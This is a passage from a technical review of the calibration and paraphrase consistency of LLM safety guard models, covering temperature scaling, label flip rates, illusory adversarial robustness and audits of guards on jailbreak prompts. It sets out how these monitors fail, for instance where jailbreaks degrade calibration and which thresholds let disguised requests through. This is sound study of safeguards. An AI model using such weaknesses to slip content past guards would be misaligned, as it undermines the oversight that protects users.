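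The MIMIC-CXR result is more informative about confidence, because ECE fell even though accuracy dropped by four points. If the model was overconfident in every bin before and after training, its average confidence fell from 0.99 to 0.92. But the test has only 196 questions, and the 95% interval for the trained model's ECE runs from 0.09 to 0.16, which includes its ECE before training.

These results do not isolate the effect of consistency, since training also used correct answers and there is no comparison with a model trained on those answers alone. Accuracy on PadChest also ranged from 52% to 92% across five training runs that differed only in their random seed, so the run in the table was among the best.

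A model can also have a low flip rate because it ignores the evidence. *Consistent but Dangerous* (2026) classifies answers by whether they stay the same under rewording and whether they depend on the image. The medical model LLaVA-Rad flipped on only 1.5% of PadChest questions, but 98.5% of its answers were "dangerous", meaning stable but not dependent on the image. Across ten model-dataset combinations, the correlation between flip rate and the share of dangerous answers was −0.89, partly because an answer that flips cannot, by definition, count as dangerous. Still, the LLaVA-Rad result is a real-world counterpart of the classifier that gives every text the same score, and of MedGemma's collapse to "Yes" under a pure consistency loss.

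## Tests of the reverse direction: whether calibrating a model makes it more consistent

Pinneri and Louizos claim that calibrating a model also makes it more consistent, citing lower label flip rates within certain ranges of confidence after temperature scaling. They recommend temperature scaling to operators who cannot retrain a guard model but want to improve both calibration and consistency.

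The claim that calibrating a model makes it more consistent could mean that recalibrating a trained model changes its decisions, that calibrating a model during training changes what it learns, or only that models with good measured calibration tend to be consistent. Each of these claims needs separate evidence.

### Why temperature scaling cannot remove a flip at 0.5

At a threshold of 0.5, the sign of the logit decides the label, and dividing by a positive $T$ cannot change a sign. With the original score $p=\sigma(z)$ and the scaled score $q=\sigma(z/T)$,

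$$\begin{aligned} p\ge 0.5 &\iff z\ge 0\\ &\iff z/T\ge 0\\ &\iff q\ge 0.5 \end{aligned}$$

Scaling doesn't change any text's predicted label, so a paraphrase and its original get different labels after scaling exactly when they did before. This also holds with more than two classes, because dividing all the logits by the same positive number preserves their order.

Pinneri and Louizos give this proof in an appendix and confirm it in their data. They calculated flip rates separately for originals that scored below 0.5 and for the rest. For all six guard models, the rates before and after scaling were identical to two decimal places. They accept that the lower flip rates within confidence ranges come from regrouping the texts, yet they present scaling as a way to improve consistency.

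### How regrouping lowers a flip rate

A small invented example shows the effect. Five originals have one paraphrase each, and the developer applies a $T$ of 5.

| Original, before and after | Paraphrase, before and after | Label flip |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 → 0.48 | 0.55 → 0.51 | Yes |
| 0.60 → 0.52 | 0.45 → 0.49 | Yes |
| 0.90 → 0.61 | 0.70 → 0.54 | No |
| 0.95 → 0.64 | 0.80 → 0.57 | No |
| 0.98 → 0.69 | 0.90 → 0.61 | No |

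Before scaling, two originals fall in the middle band (0.25 to 0.75) and both flip, so the band's flip rate is 100%. After scaling, all five originals fall in the band and the same two flip, so the rate is 40%.

The next table shows the flip rates that Pinneri and Louizos report for each band, before and after scaling. "Trained" marks models that had paraphrase training.

| Model | $T$ | Unsafe band | Middle band | Safe band |
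|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 1B | 5.00 | 75.0% → 56.3% | 76.9% → 47.3% | 0.80% → 0.26% |
| Llama Guard 8B | 5.00 | 50.0% → 28.6% | 83.3% → 32.3% | 0.25% → 0.05% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 5.00 | 53.1% → 0% | 51.4% → 3.0% | 0.49% → 0% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 5.00 | 38.9% → 0% | 50.0% → 3.2% | 0.58% → 0% |
| Granite Guardian 2B | 1.13 | 35.7% → 42.9% | 48.6% → 64.2% | 0.77% → 0.91% |
| Granite Guardian 8B | 0.96 | 60.0% → 63.6% | 23.6% → 37.3% | 0.06% → 0.11% |
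| Granite Guardian 2B, trained | 0.75 | 9.0% → 18.6% | 36.2% → 59.7% | 0.44% → 0.73% |
| Granite Guardian 8B, trained | 0.57 | 0% → 18.2% | 15.8% → 28.6% | 0% → 0.19% |

ShieldGemma 2B shows the most striking fall, from 51.4% to 3.0%. With a $T$ of 5, the middle band includes every original whose unscaled score was between about 0.004 and 0.996. Most of the added texts were ones the model confidently scored as safe, which seldom flip, so they lowered the rate.

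After scaling, all the model's flips were in the middle band, where the flip rate was 3.0%, so its overall flip rate was at most 3.0%. Scaling cannot change the overall rate, so it was also at most 3.0% before scaling. The 51.4% therefore applied to only a small group of originals.

The same reasoning helps answer whether paraphrase training reduced the total number of flips, which the flip rates on either side of 0.5 left open. After training, ShieldGemma 2B flipped on 33.8% of the originals it scored unsafe and 3.6% of those it scored safe, so its overall rate was at least 3.6%. If all these rates describe the same originals, training slightly increased the total number of flips, even though it nearly halved the rate among originals scored unsafe.

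When $T$ is below 1, the regrouping works in the opposite direction. In the trained 8B Granite Guardian, a $T$ of 0.57 moved originals that had scored between about 0.65 and 0.75 from the middle band into the safe band. These texts probably flip less often than those nearer 0.5 but more often than those nearer 1, so moving them would raise the flip rate in both bands. Because no label changed, this rise would not mean that scaling harms consistency, just as a fall within bands does not mean that scaling improves it.

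The rows for the two untrained Granite models are harder to explain. In the 2B model, a $T$ of 1.13 can only move originals into the middle band, which already had the highest flip rate. All three rates could then rise only if the total number of flips rose, and the proof rules that out. In the 8B model, a $T$ of 0.96 shifts the edges of the middle band by less than 0.01, too little to explain a rise from 23.6% to 37.3% unless many scores lay right at the edges. A lower temperature than the one reported, or a different set of originals, could account for both rows. Either possibility also makes the conclusion about ShieldGemma's total less certain.

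### Smaller gaps between scores

Scaling can also make a model look more consistent by pulling all its scores towards 0.5. The two polite refusals that one guard model scored at 0.98 and 0.41 would score 0.69 and 0.48 with a $T$ of 5. The gap would shrink from 0.57 to 0.20, but the model would still label one safe and the other unsafe. The gap between a harmless text at 0.98 and a harmful one at 0.02 would also shrink, from 0.96 to 0.37.

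For very confident scores, the gap can grow instead. Two paraphrases scored at 0.999 and 0.98 would move to 0.80 and 0.69, widening their gap from 0.02 to 0.11. The variance of scores within paraphrase sets can therefore go up or down without any change in which inputs the model can distinguish.

To avoid this problem, one can divide the average logit gap within paraphrase sets by the average logit gap between texts with different meanings. Temperature scaling divides both gaps by $T$, so the ratio stays the same. The ratio would fall if training made the model less sensitive to wording but kept its sensitivity to meaning.

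### Thresholds other than 0.5

If the operator uses another threshold $t$ and keeps it after scaling, some decisions do change:

$$\sigma(z/T)\ge t \iff p\ge \sigma\!\left(T\log\frac{t}{1-t}\right)$$

With a threshold of 0.8 and $T = 2$, a text passes only if its unscaled score was at least 0.94. Scaling can therefore remove label flips or create them. If an original scores 0.90 and its paraphrase 0.70, only the original passes before scaling, but the scores then drop to 0.75 and 0.60 and both fail, which removes the flip. A pair at 0.98 and 0.85 passes before scaling, but the scores then drop to 0.88 and 0.70, so only the original passes and the label flips.

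The operator could have produced the same changes by raising the threshold on the unscaled scores from 0.8 to 0.94. Lowering the threshold on the scaled scores to 0.67 would restore all the original decisions. The number of flips depends on how many paraphrase sets have scores on both sides of the new cutoff. Recalibration methods that also add a constant to the logit can change labels even at a threshold of 0.5, but this is also equivalent to moving the threshold.

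### Apparent robustness from extreme confidence

Recalibration can also change the result of a robustness test without changing the model's robustness. Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this with text classifiers in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*. The attacks they used change words or characters step by step, guided by the model's gradients or by changes in its confidence. If the model's confidence stays near an extreme value, the attack has little to guide it and often fails, even though texts that would fool the model still exist.

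Raina and colleagues made a sentiment classifier for film reviews extremely overconfident or underconfident by changing only its temperature. They also tested models that had become overconfident by accident, during adversarial training that rescaled the gradients. To check whether the models' apparent robustness was real, they attacked a copy of each model with a corrected temperature and gave the resulting texts to the uncorrected model. They chose the corrected temperature either by ordinary calibration or by searching for the value at which the attack worked best.

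The table shows the accuracy under one of four attacks. Clean accuracy was between 88% and 89% for every model.

| Model | Average confidence | Direct attack | After calibration | After temperature search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 97.1% | 20.4% | not reported | not reported |
| Made overconfident | 99.98% | 59.3% | 20.5% | 20.9% |
| Made underconfident | 50.0% | 25.2% | 27.6% | 20.9% |
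| Adversarial training (DDi-AT) | 99.97% | 61.1% | 23.1% | 22.2% |
| Adversarial training (PGD), rescaled gradients | 99.96% | 64.5% | 25.2% | not reported |

Overconfidence almost tripled the model's apparent robustness, and ordinary calibration removed the whole gain. The invariance proof shows that the gain could not be real, because the standard and overconfident models give every text the same label. Ordinary calibration did not work for the underconfident model, and only the temperature search brought its accuracy back to about the standard level. Raina and colleagues suggest that the small temperatures such a model needs are harder for the optimiser to find.

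Adversarial training brought a modest but real improvement. With PGD and ordinary gradients, accuracy under the same attack was 26.7%, close to the 25.2% that remained after calibration removed the effect of overconfidence.

In these tests, better calibration lowered the measured robustness. A study that compares ECE with accuracy under attack could therefore find a misleading correlation unless it rescales each model before attacking it, as Raina and colleagues recommend. Fixed sets of paraphrases avoid this problem because nobody searches for them using the model's scores. The experiments covered encoder models such as DeBERTa, which are smaller and older in design than the language models behind current guard models.

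### Training at a high temperature

Raina and colleagues found a more lasting effect when they changed the temperature during training. Dividing the logits by a large number brings the class probabilities closer together, so the network has to push its logits further apart to fit the labels. A network trained with a $T$ of 200 was 31.5% accurate under the attack in the table, compared with 21.4% for a similar network trained at the usual temperature of 1. Both figures are from attacks on recalibrated copies, so extreme confidence can't explain the difference. Accuracy improved by 3 to 14 points across all four attacks, while clean accuracy fell by one point.

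Training temperature therefore changes what a network learns, but this is not evidence that calibration improves robustness, because Raina and colleagues did not choose the temperature to match confidence to accuracy. A network that learns widely spaced logits and then runs at a temperature of 1 is likely to be very overconfident, so it may gain real robustness while its calibration gets worse.

Later results for text are similar. *Tougher Text, Smarter Models* (2025) reports that higher training temperatures generally made text classifiers more robust, although on one dataset the loss of accuracy under attack grew slightly at a temperature of 20.

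For images, the evidence is less convincing. Xuan, Yang and Li (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Temperature Scaling in Softmax for Classification*, trained a 50-layer network on CIFAR-10 at several temperatures and tested it at temperature 1. Raising the training temperature from 1 to 50 increased accuracy under a PGD attack from 0% to 93.0%, but accuracy under a different attack rose only from 19.2% to 36.1%. Adversarial training of the same architecture reached only 42.6% under PGD, so reaching 93.0% without it suggests that the attack failed. Xuan and colleagues did not rescale the network to check. They attribute the result to weak and poorly directed gradients, and acknowledge that the network is not robust to attacks that aim for a chosen wrong class.

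Their results on corrupted images do not depend on how well an attack searches for adversarial examples. Accuracy rose from 72.5% to 74.4% on CIFAR-10 and from 46.5% to 49.9% on CIFAR-100, but a pretrained transformer showed no such gain. They did not measure calibration.

### Label smoothing and focal loss

Label smoothing often improves calibration in overconfident networks, so it is a more direct test of whether calibrating a model during training makes it robust. *Adversarial Robustness via Label-Smoothing* (Goibert, 2019) reported that the method made image classifiers more robust to several attacks, so the answer seemed at the time to be yes.

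In *Label Smoothing and Adversarial Robustness* (2020), Fu, Chen and colleagues then ran more thorough tests on a CIFAR-10 network trained with label smoothing, using PGD, two newer attacks that restart the search several times, and adversarial images made for a different network.

| Test | Label smoothing | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 94.7% | 86.8% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 74.8% | 51.2% |
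| Restarts with different target classes | 25.0% | 50.3% |
| Restarts from varied starting points | 0.2% | 49.1% |
| PGD images made for another network | 8.2% | 85.2% |

Smoothing greatly raised accuracy under PGD, which was zero without it, but the stronger attacks removed most or all of that gain. The adversarially trained network kept about 50% accuracy under the same attacks. The images in the last row were made without any access to the smoothed network, yet they fooled it more than 90% of the time. Fu and colleagues conclude that label smoothing provides no real or stable robustness. *Guidance Through Surrogate* (2022) found that smoothing can also inflate the measured robustness of adversarially trained networks.

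The smoothed network was not well calibrated either. Fu and colleagues used a smoothing factor of 0.9, which, with ten classes, gives the correct class a target of only 0.19. The range of logits they report implies a confidence of about 0.2 for a network that is right 95% of the time. Smoothing markedly affected PGD only when the factor exceeded 0.3, where the target is already down to 0.73. The apparent robustness thus came from severe underconfidence, much as it did for the text model with lowered confidence.

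Focal loss reduces overconfidence in a different way. If $p$ is the probability of the true class, the loss is

$$-(1-p)^{\gamma}\log p$$

where $\gamma$ sets the strength of the effect. With $\gamma=3$, the extra factor is 0.125 at a probability of 0.5 and 0.001 at 0.9, so the network gains little from raising its confidence further. *AdaFocal* (2022) found that no single $\gamma$ gave the best calibration at every level of confidence, and some settings left networks underconfident.

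*Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss* (2020) reports that focal loss improves calibration and the detection of images unlike the training data. However, a network that detects an unfamiliar image may still misclassify it. Chiron and colleagues tested robustness directly in their Lipschitz experiments and found that focal loss improved calibration without making the network harder to attack.

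### Calibrated pseudo-labels

Calibration during training could have a more direct effect in semi-supervised learning, where an overconfident network accepts more wrong pseudo-labels and then learns from them. In *On the Importance of Calibration in Semi-Supervised Learning*, Loh, Dangovski and colleagues (2022) tried to break this cycle.

They replaced the network's last layer with one that has a probability distribution over its weights. For each unlabelled image, they drew several sets of weights, averaged the resulting predictions and accepted the pseudo-label only if the predictions varied little. They added this layer to several methods, including UDA, a relative of FixMatch that uses sharpened probabilities as targets.

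With 400 labelled CIFAR-100 images, UDA's accuracy rose from 44.0% to 59.7%, and its ECE fell from 0.491 to 0.310. If both networks were overconfident in every bin, average confidence fell only from 93% to 91%, so most of the fall in ECE came from higher accuracy. Gains were smaller with more labels. For FixMatch with 10,000 labelled images, ECE fell from 0.147 to 0.139 and accuracy stayed at 78.1%.

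Loh and colleagues measured only accuracy and ECE, not how often the network gave different labels to altered copies of an image, so their results do not show whether it became more consistent. The effect of calibration is also hard to isolate, because the new layer changed which pseudo-labels the network accepted, and for UDA the researchers also greatly reduced the sharpening.

They also tested weight averaging, which produces the pseudo-labels using an average of the network's weights over training. In one run, ECE dropped and accuracy jumped as soon as averaging began. This timing suggests averaging caused both changes, but it does not show that better calibration caused the higher accuracy.

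The closest experiment on guard models is UniGuard, but Pham and colleagues did not report label flips, so the effect of its calibration loss on consistency is still unknown.

### Whether good calibration predicts consistency

Whether or not calibration causes consistency, the six untrained guard models give little support for using a low ECE to pick a consistent model. The two Granite models had by far the lowest ECE but the highest flip rates for originals scored safe. For originals scored unsafe, they flipped more often than the two ShieldGemma models, which had the highest ECE. Six models from three families are too few to establish a trend, and the flip rates and ECE were measured on different texts.

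*Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) reports that estimates built from calibrated probabilities stayed within a preset margin under paraphrasing in at least 93.8% of cases, across 24 scenarios. Without the same test on uncalibrated probabilities, this result cannot show that calibration contributed to the stability.

*Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) is less relevant than its title suggests. It measures consistency by repeating an identical prompt ten times, and calibration by whether a model uses words such as "likely" and "unlikely" in the right order of probability. A model can be consistent in this sense and still change its answer when the prompt is worded differently.

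The forward direction has better experimental support. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) found that sampling a language model's answers across paraphrases of a prompt improved calibration without lowering accuracy, and that more varied paraphrasing helped more. A comparable test of the reverse direction would train two guard models that differ only in whether training includes a calibration loss, then count how often each model's labels flip across the same set of paraphrases.

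## Audits of the confidence scores of existing safety classifiers

Audits of released guard models can show whether accuracy, consistency and calibration occur together. More accurate guards tend to be better calibrated, but the correlation is weak and arises partly because ECE depends on accuracy. Very few audits measure both consistency and calibration on the same models, and those that do show no clear relation between them.

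### Nine guard models on twelve benchmarks

Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, tested nine open guard models on twelve public benchmarks. All nine can classify a chatbot's response, and six can also classify a user's prompt. The models output the verdict as a word, such as "safe" or "unsafe". Liu and colleagues calculated confidence by applying the softmax to the logits of the two possible verdict words only.

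On prompts, average ECE ranged from 14.4% for WildGuard to 28.5% for the original Llama Guard. On responses, it ranged from 11.4% for MD-Judge to 28.0% for the HarmBench benchmark's Llama 2-based classifier. Results also varied widely between benchmarks. WildGuard's ECE was 4.4% on a small set of harmful prompts and 33.8% on OpenAI's moderation dataset.

Liu and colleagues conclude that current guards tend to be overconfident. Their full set of reliability diagrams shows overconfidence in six of the nine guards, all except MD-Judge and two Aegis guards. On nearly every benchmark, the three versions of Llama Guard missed harmful texts more often than they flagged safe ones. On one set of prompts, the original version flagged 2.4% of the safe prompts and missed 60.9% of the harmful ones.

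Overconfidence doesn't explain all of these figures, because it can add no more to ECE than the error rate. The original Llama Guard missed 49.8% of HarmBench's harmful prompts, yet its ECE on them was 68.1%. Many of its correct decisions may have had low confidence, or the calculation may have used the score for one class, although Liu and colleagues define ECE by the confidence in the verdict. In either case, the guard gave harmful prompts too low a probability of being unsafe.

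### Attacked prompts and different response writers

Jailbreaks are prompts that disguise a harmful request so that a chatbot will answer it. The table compares each guard's ECE on HarmBench's plain prompts and on a set of jailbreaks from the same benchmark.

| Guard | Plain harmful prompts | Jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 68.1% | 69.3% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 30.3% | 59.6% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 8.8% | 46.2% |
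| Aegis, defensive | 50.5% | 40.4% |
| Aegis, permissive | 59.4% | 54.4% |
| WildGuard | 6.3% | 34.9% |
| Average | 37.2% | 50.8% |

WildGuard and Llama Guard 3 had the two lowest ECEs on plain harmful prompts, but their ECEs were more than five times as high on jailbreaks, which disguise harmful requests. The length of the jailbreaks does not seem to explain the increase, since all three Llama Guards had their lowest ECE on the longest prompts.

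WildGuard still had an F1 score of 92.8% on the jailbreaks. If this score is for the unsafe class, its error rate was at most 13.4%, so overconfidence can explain less than half of its ECE of 34.9%. Many of its correct decisions probably had scores only a little above 0.5. If so, blocking prompts that score above 0.5 would catch most of these attacks, but blocking only those above 0.8 could let many through.

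Jailbreaks had no such effect on the calibration of response judgments. ECE on responses averaged 21.3% across all nine guards on the ordinary benchmarks and 20.3% on the jailbreak set. Liu and colleagues suggest that an attack changes the prompt more than the response.

ECE varied with the chatbot that wrote the response. For Llama Guard 2, it was 5.8% on responses from Qwen and 39.4% on those from Zephyr. For WildGuard, it ranged from 9.2% on Qwen's responses to 37.3% on Koala's. Liu and colleagues suspect that some guard models were trained on responses from only one chatbot.

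Some of this variation is noise, because each chatbot contributed only 33 to 69 responses. With so few, even a perfectly calibrated guard could have an ECE of about 0.1 by chance, but the largest differences are much larger than that. Most guards had an ECE of zero on responses from GPT-4 and Claude 2, but those responses were plain refusals, which are too easy to classify to be a good test of calibration.

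### Corrections after training

Liu and colleagues tried three corrections that leave the guards' weights unchanged. For temperature scaling, they fitted $T$ on XSTest, a set of 450 prompts in which many safe ones sound alarming, and used it on all the other benchmarks. This lowered average ECE on responses for eight of the nine guards, by 0.5 to 3.3 points.

Temperature scaling worked better when $T$ was fitted on data similar to the test data. On WildGuardMix prompts, the original Llama Guard's ECE was 28.6% without scaling, 26.0% with the XSTest temperature and 19.9% with a temperature fitted on 100 WildGuardMix examples. For Llama Guard 3 on responses, the XSTest temperature raised ECE from 11.1% to 13.0%, while a temperature fitted on matching data lowered it to 8.6%.

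Contextual calibration needs no labelled data. It measures the guard's scores for an empty input, such as a single space, and treats any preference for one label as bias. It then divides each class probability by its value for the empty input and rescales the results to sum to 1. Llama Guard 3 gave a blank prompt a safety score of 0.905, so a prompt with a score of 0.98 drops to

$$\frac{0.98/0.905}{0.98/0.905+0.02/0.095}=0.84$$

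This subtracts a constant from every logit, so it also moves the decision threshold. A prompt now needs an original score above 0.905 to pass as safe.

WildGuard gave a blank prompt a safety score of 0.995, so after the correction it classifies only prompts that score higher as safe. Its ECE fell to 0.2% or less on the two benchmarks that contain only harmful prompts, but rose from 33.8% to 58.7% on OpenAI's dataset, where 69% of prompts are safe. This suggests that the corrected guard flagged nearly every prompt as harmful.

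For the other five guards, contextual calibration lowered average ECE on prompts by 0.2 to 2.9 points. These gains are small, although Liu and colleagues call the method "impressively effective". On responses, the method raised ECE for seven of the nine guards.

The third method, batch calibration, estimates the bias from a batch of unlabelled texts. It raised average ECE on prompts for all six guards. If every text in the batch is harmful, the method treats the guard's correct tendency to answer "unsafe" as bias and removes it.

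### Newer guards and their confident errors

Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, compared 13 guards on seven benchmarks. One of them, LLaDA-Guard, is their own. Most guards predict a verdict from the text, but LLaDA-Guard hides some of the text's words and estimates how probable they are under each label. Its logit is the difference between two log-likelihoods:

$$s=\log p(\text{text}\mid\text{unsafe})-\log p(\text{text}\mid\text{safe})$$

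LLaDA-Guard had the lowest average ECE, at 0.0875, compared with 0.0951 for Llama Guard 3, 0.1091 for WildGuard and 0.1384 for the largest Qwen3Guard. Its lead over Llama Guard 3 was less than one percentage point, and on BeaverTails five other guards had a lower ECE than LLaDA-Guard. Qwen3Guard was the best of the 13 guards at ranking unsafe texts above safe ones, so its weaker calibration did not come from poor detection.

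Across the 13 guards, the rank correlation between a high average F1 and a low average ECE is about 0.63, calculated here from the averages that Lek and colleagues report. More accurate guards tend to be better calibrated, but there are many exceptions. For example, Llama Guard 3 ranks eighth for F1 and second for calibration.

Lek and colleagues also report an overconfident error rate, the share of all texts that a guard misclassifies with a confidence above 90%. ECE does not show this directly. Suppose one guard makes every decision at 95% confidence and is right 85% of the time, while another makes every decision at 85% confidence and is right 75% of the time. Both have an ECE of 0.10, but the overconfident error rate is 15% for the first and zero for the second. An operator who sends only decisions below 90% confidence to human review would miss all of the first guard's errors.

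LLaDA-Guard was low on both measures, and Qwen3Guard was substantially higher on both. The overconfident error rate is zero for any guard whose confidence stays below 90%, however uninformative its scores are. A perfectly calibrated guard that makes all its decisions at 0.95 confidence has a rate of 5%.

Llama Guard 4 probably gives the most extreme scores in the comparison. Its average ECE and average Brier score were both 0.127, as expected if nearly all its scores were close to 0 or 1, because both measures then equal the error rate. Its average log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the true label, was 1.69, compared with 0.47 for Llama Guard 3. If errors account for nearly all of this loss, the average loss per error is about 13, which corresponds to a probability of around two in a million for the true label.

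The study does not isolate the reason for LLaDA-Guard's calibration. Lek and colleagues also ran the same weights as an ordinary guard that predicts a verdict, but they compared only how well the two versions detect unsafe texts, not their calibration. Averaging may be part of the reason, because LLaDA-Guard averages its likelihoods over several random choices of hidden words, and ECE on a validation set fell when they used more than one. The calibration comparison between guards also uses scores without temperature scaling, which fits a single number and might close part of the gap.

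The ECE of one guard can differ greatly between studies, even on the same benchmark. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3 on BeaverTails, Liu and colleagues report 32.3%, Lek and colleagues 26.6%, and Pinneri and Louizos 25.6%. For the smallest Qwen3Guard, Lek and colleagues report 10.5%, while Pham and colleagues measured 2.1% before applying their own training. The studies may differ in the prompt template, the sample of texts and the ECE bins. Qwen3Guard also has several modes, and Lek and colleagues used the strict one. An operator can therefore compare guards more reliably within one study than across several.

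Some studies measure calibration against something other than labels. In *ProbGuard*, Huang, Yao and colleagues (2026) trained a guard to estimate from the first few words of a response how likely the rest is to be unsafe. They had a chatbot continue each opening 16 times and used the share of unsafe continuations as the correct answer. For responses from the chatbot Qwen3-8B on one dataset, the guard's ECE was 2.5%, compared with 9.8% for the best alternative.

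These figures cannot be compared with those for ordinary guards. If half the continuations are unsafe, a predicted risk of 0.5 has a Brier score of zero against the proportion of unsafe continuations but 0.25 against the label of a single finished response. Most of the competing guards were also trained to label completed text rather than forecast it. ProbGuard, like LLaDA-Guard, was tested by the researchers who developed it.

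### Scores that are all 0 or 1

Some guards write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026) compares one such guard with Na's own ResponseGuard, which reads text and images and produces a score in a single step. ResponseGuard had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 4.3%, which temperature scaling reduced to 1.5%. Of the reasoning guard's scores, 99.8% were 0 or 1.

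If a guard scores every response either 0 or 1, an operator cannot trade recall against false positives by changing the threshold. Suppose the guard scores 1,000 harmful and 10,000 harmless responses, giving a 1 to 800 of the harmful ones and 1,000 of the harmless ones, and a 0 to the rest. Every threshold between 0 and 1 produces the same decisions, with a recall of 80% and a false-positive rate of 10%.

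If the operator can accept false alarms on only 1% of harmless responses, the guard must stop flagging 90% of the harmless responses it now flags. These have the same score as the harmful responses it flags, so the operator can only choose at random which flags to keep, and would keep 80 of the 800 correct detections. Na found a loss of this size in the reasoning guard, which kept about 10% of its recall at a false-positive rate of 1%. He gives no comparable figure for ResponseGuard.

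Temperature scaling can't help here, because it never separates equal scores. ECE may not reveal the problem either. In the example, the guard makes 1,200 errors in 11,000 decisions, so its ECE is 10.9%, the same as WildGuard's average in the tests by Lek and colleagues.

ResponseGuard's confidence scores help identify its errors. Sending the least confident half of cases to a reviewer reduced its error rate on the rest from 17.2% to 5.5%. It was still somewhat overconfident. Its average confidence was 0.895 on text, about five points above its accuracy, and 0.835 on images, about four points above.

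When Na had the reasoning guard write its reasoning again, with some randomness, only 2.5% of its verdicts on text and 7.8% on images changed. A guard can thus give the same verdict nearly every time even though its scores are almost useless for setting a threshold. Because this test repeats the same input, it does not measure consistency under rewording.

### Token probabilities and stated confidence

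Reasoning does not always worsen a model's calibration. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) includes a version of Llama 3.1 8B that its developers had trained to reason. That model's ECE was 0.109, compared with 0.368 for the ordinary instruction-tuned version.

Hu built a test from seven safety benchmarks, taking about 200 texts from each, half harmful and half harmless, and used it to compare six general-purpose language models with four dedicated guards. For the general-purpose models, he recorded two kinds of confidence: the probability the model assigns to its chosen answer (token probability) and a rating from 1 to 10 that it writes (stated confidence). The last column gives the temperature that best calibrates the token probabilities.

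| Model | Accuracy | Harmful texts missed | ECE, token probability | ECE, stated confidence | Best $T$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B | 86.4% | 8.7% | 0.126 | 0.088 | 5.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 82.7% | 7.5% | 0.168 | 0.105 | 6.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 79.5% | 26.1% | 0.195 | 0.086 | 8.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 74.5% | 10.2% | 0.197 | 0.166 | 5.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.8% | 54.1% | 0.127 | 0.040 | 2.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.6% | 7.7% | 0.368 | 0.189 | 9.0 |

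Stated confidence was better calibrated in every model, but token probability was more reliably lower for wrong decisions than for right ones. A likely reason is that stated confidence used a ten-point scale, so many texts got the same score and couldn't be ranked against each other.

Temperature scaling removes most of the advantage of stated confidence. A single fitted temperature cut the ECE of token probabilities by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0 without changing their order. Even a 2.8-fold reduction would bring the ECE of token probabilities below that of stated confidence for five of the six models. Stated confidence remains useful when a provider does not reveal token probabilities.

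OLMo shows why a low ECE is a poor basis for choosing a classifier. Its token probabilities were almost as well calibrated as those of Qwen2.5 32B, but it missed more than half of the harmful texts. Its confidence was also less useful than Gemma's for finding errors. Sending the least confident half of the texts to human review lowered the error rate on the rest from 32% to 25% for OLMo and from 17% to 8% for Gemma.

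The overall ECE can also hide a large difference in calibration between harmful and harmless texts. Llama 3.1 flagged 85% of harmless texts. Its ECE was 0.03 on harmful texts, where flagging is correct, and 0.73 on harmless ones. Its calibration in use would therefore depend heavily on the share of incoming texts that are harmful.

The dedicated guards were better calibrated than the general models. On benchmarks that did not overlap with the guards' training data, their average ECE was 0.13, compared with 0.205 for the general models. The guards also raised fewer false alarms, but Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5% of harmful texts and ShieldGemma missed 50.2%. ShieldGemma's policy covers only four types of harm, so part of its miss rate reflects a mismatch between that policy and the benchmarks.

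### Calibration after the underlying model changes

Some safety classifiers are small models that take as input the embeddings of a larger model, the lists of numbers it uses to represent text. If a developer updates the larger model, the embeddings change but the classifier stays the same. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) simulated this in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* by adding random noise to the embeddings of online comments and testing a toxicity classifier trained on the original embeddings.

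The noise reduced the classifier's ROC-AUC from 85% to 50%, or chance. Average confidence fell by only 14%, from 0.85 to 0.73, while accuracy dropped to 51.7%. According to Sahoo and colleagues, 72% of the errors had a confidence above 0.8, though other figures in the study imply about 80%. ECE rose from 1.2% without noise to 22.6% at the highest noise level. At that level, decisions with a confidence of 0.9 were right only 56% of the time.

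Confidence stays high because the classifier is linear. For an embedding $z$ it computes the logit $w\cdot z+b$, and noise $\varepsilon$ changes this to

$$w\cdot z+b+w\cdot\varepsilon$$

Noise can reverse the sign of the logit without reducing its magnitude. If a toxic comment has a logit of 2, the classifier correctly labels it toxic with a confidence of 0.88. If noise adds −5, the logit becomes −3, and the classifier labels the comment harmless with a confidence of 0.95.

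The initial ECE of 1.2% did not predict this failure, because calibration depends on the inputs used to measure it as well as on the classifier. A temperature fitted before the update has the same limitation. Average confidence is also a weak indicator of failure, since a fall from 0.85 to 0.73 could equally mean that users had started sending more ambiguous texts. Only labelled examples from after the update would show that half the decisions were wrong.

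It is unknown how often real updates do this much damage. Sahoo and colleagues describe the noise that destroyed the classifier as a rotation of about 1°, but their own formula gives about 31°. The embeddings have length 1 and 896 coordinates, so noise of 0.02 per coordinate has a total length of about 0.02 × √896 = 0.60, and random noise is nearly perpendicular to the embedding. Sahoo and colleagues did not test an actual update, and they caution that real updates may change embeddings in other ways.

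A guard model that reads plain text does not depend on another model's embeddings, but it can still lose calibration when the chatbot it monitors changes, as the differences between response writers in the audit by Liu and colleagues suggest. Using a separate model to judge whether a guard is right does not avoid the problem. *CorrectGuard* (2026), which proposes such a method for guards whose inner workings the operator cannot see, cites earlier work in which a similar estimator became less calibrated on unfamiliar data.

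### Flips and calibration on the same models

No published audit seems to report both label flips and expected calibration error (ECE) for a range of guard models on the same paraphrased texts. Pinneri and Louizos measured both in six guard models, but used different texts for the two measurements. The remaining evidence comes from narrower tests.

Lek and colleagues tested a different kind of consistency. They paired each of 250 safe responses with a safe prompt and with an unsafe one, and asked each guard to judge only the response, so the verdict should not depend on the prompt. The table shows how much the share of "unsafe" verdicts rose when the prompt was unsafe, alongside each guard's average F1 and ECE. Ranges cover the different sizes of a guard.

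| Guard | F1 | ECE | Rise in "unsafe" verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-Guard | 84.9 | 8.8% | 6.0 points |
| Llama Guard 3 | 78.1 | 9.5% | 20.8 points |
| WildGuard | 84.8 | 10.9% | 30.8 points |
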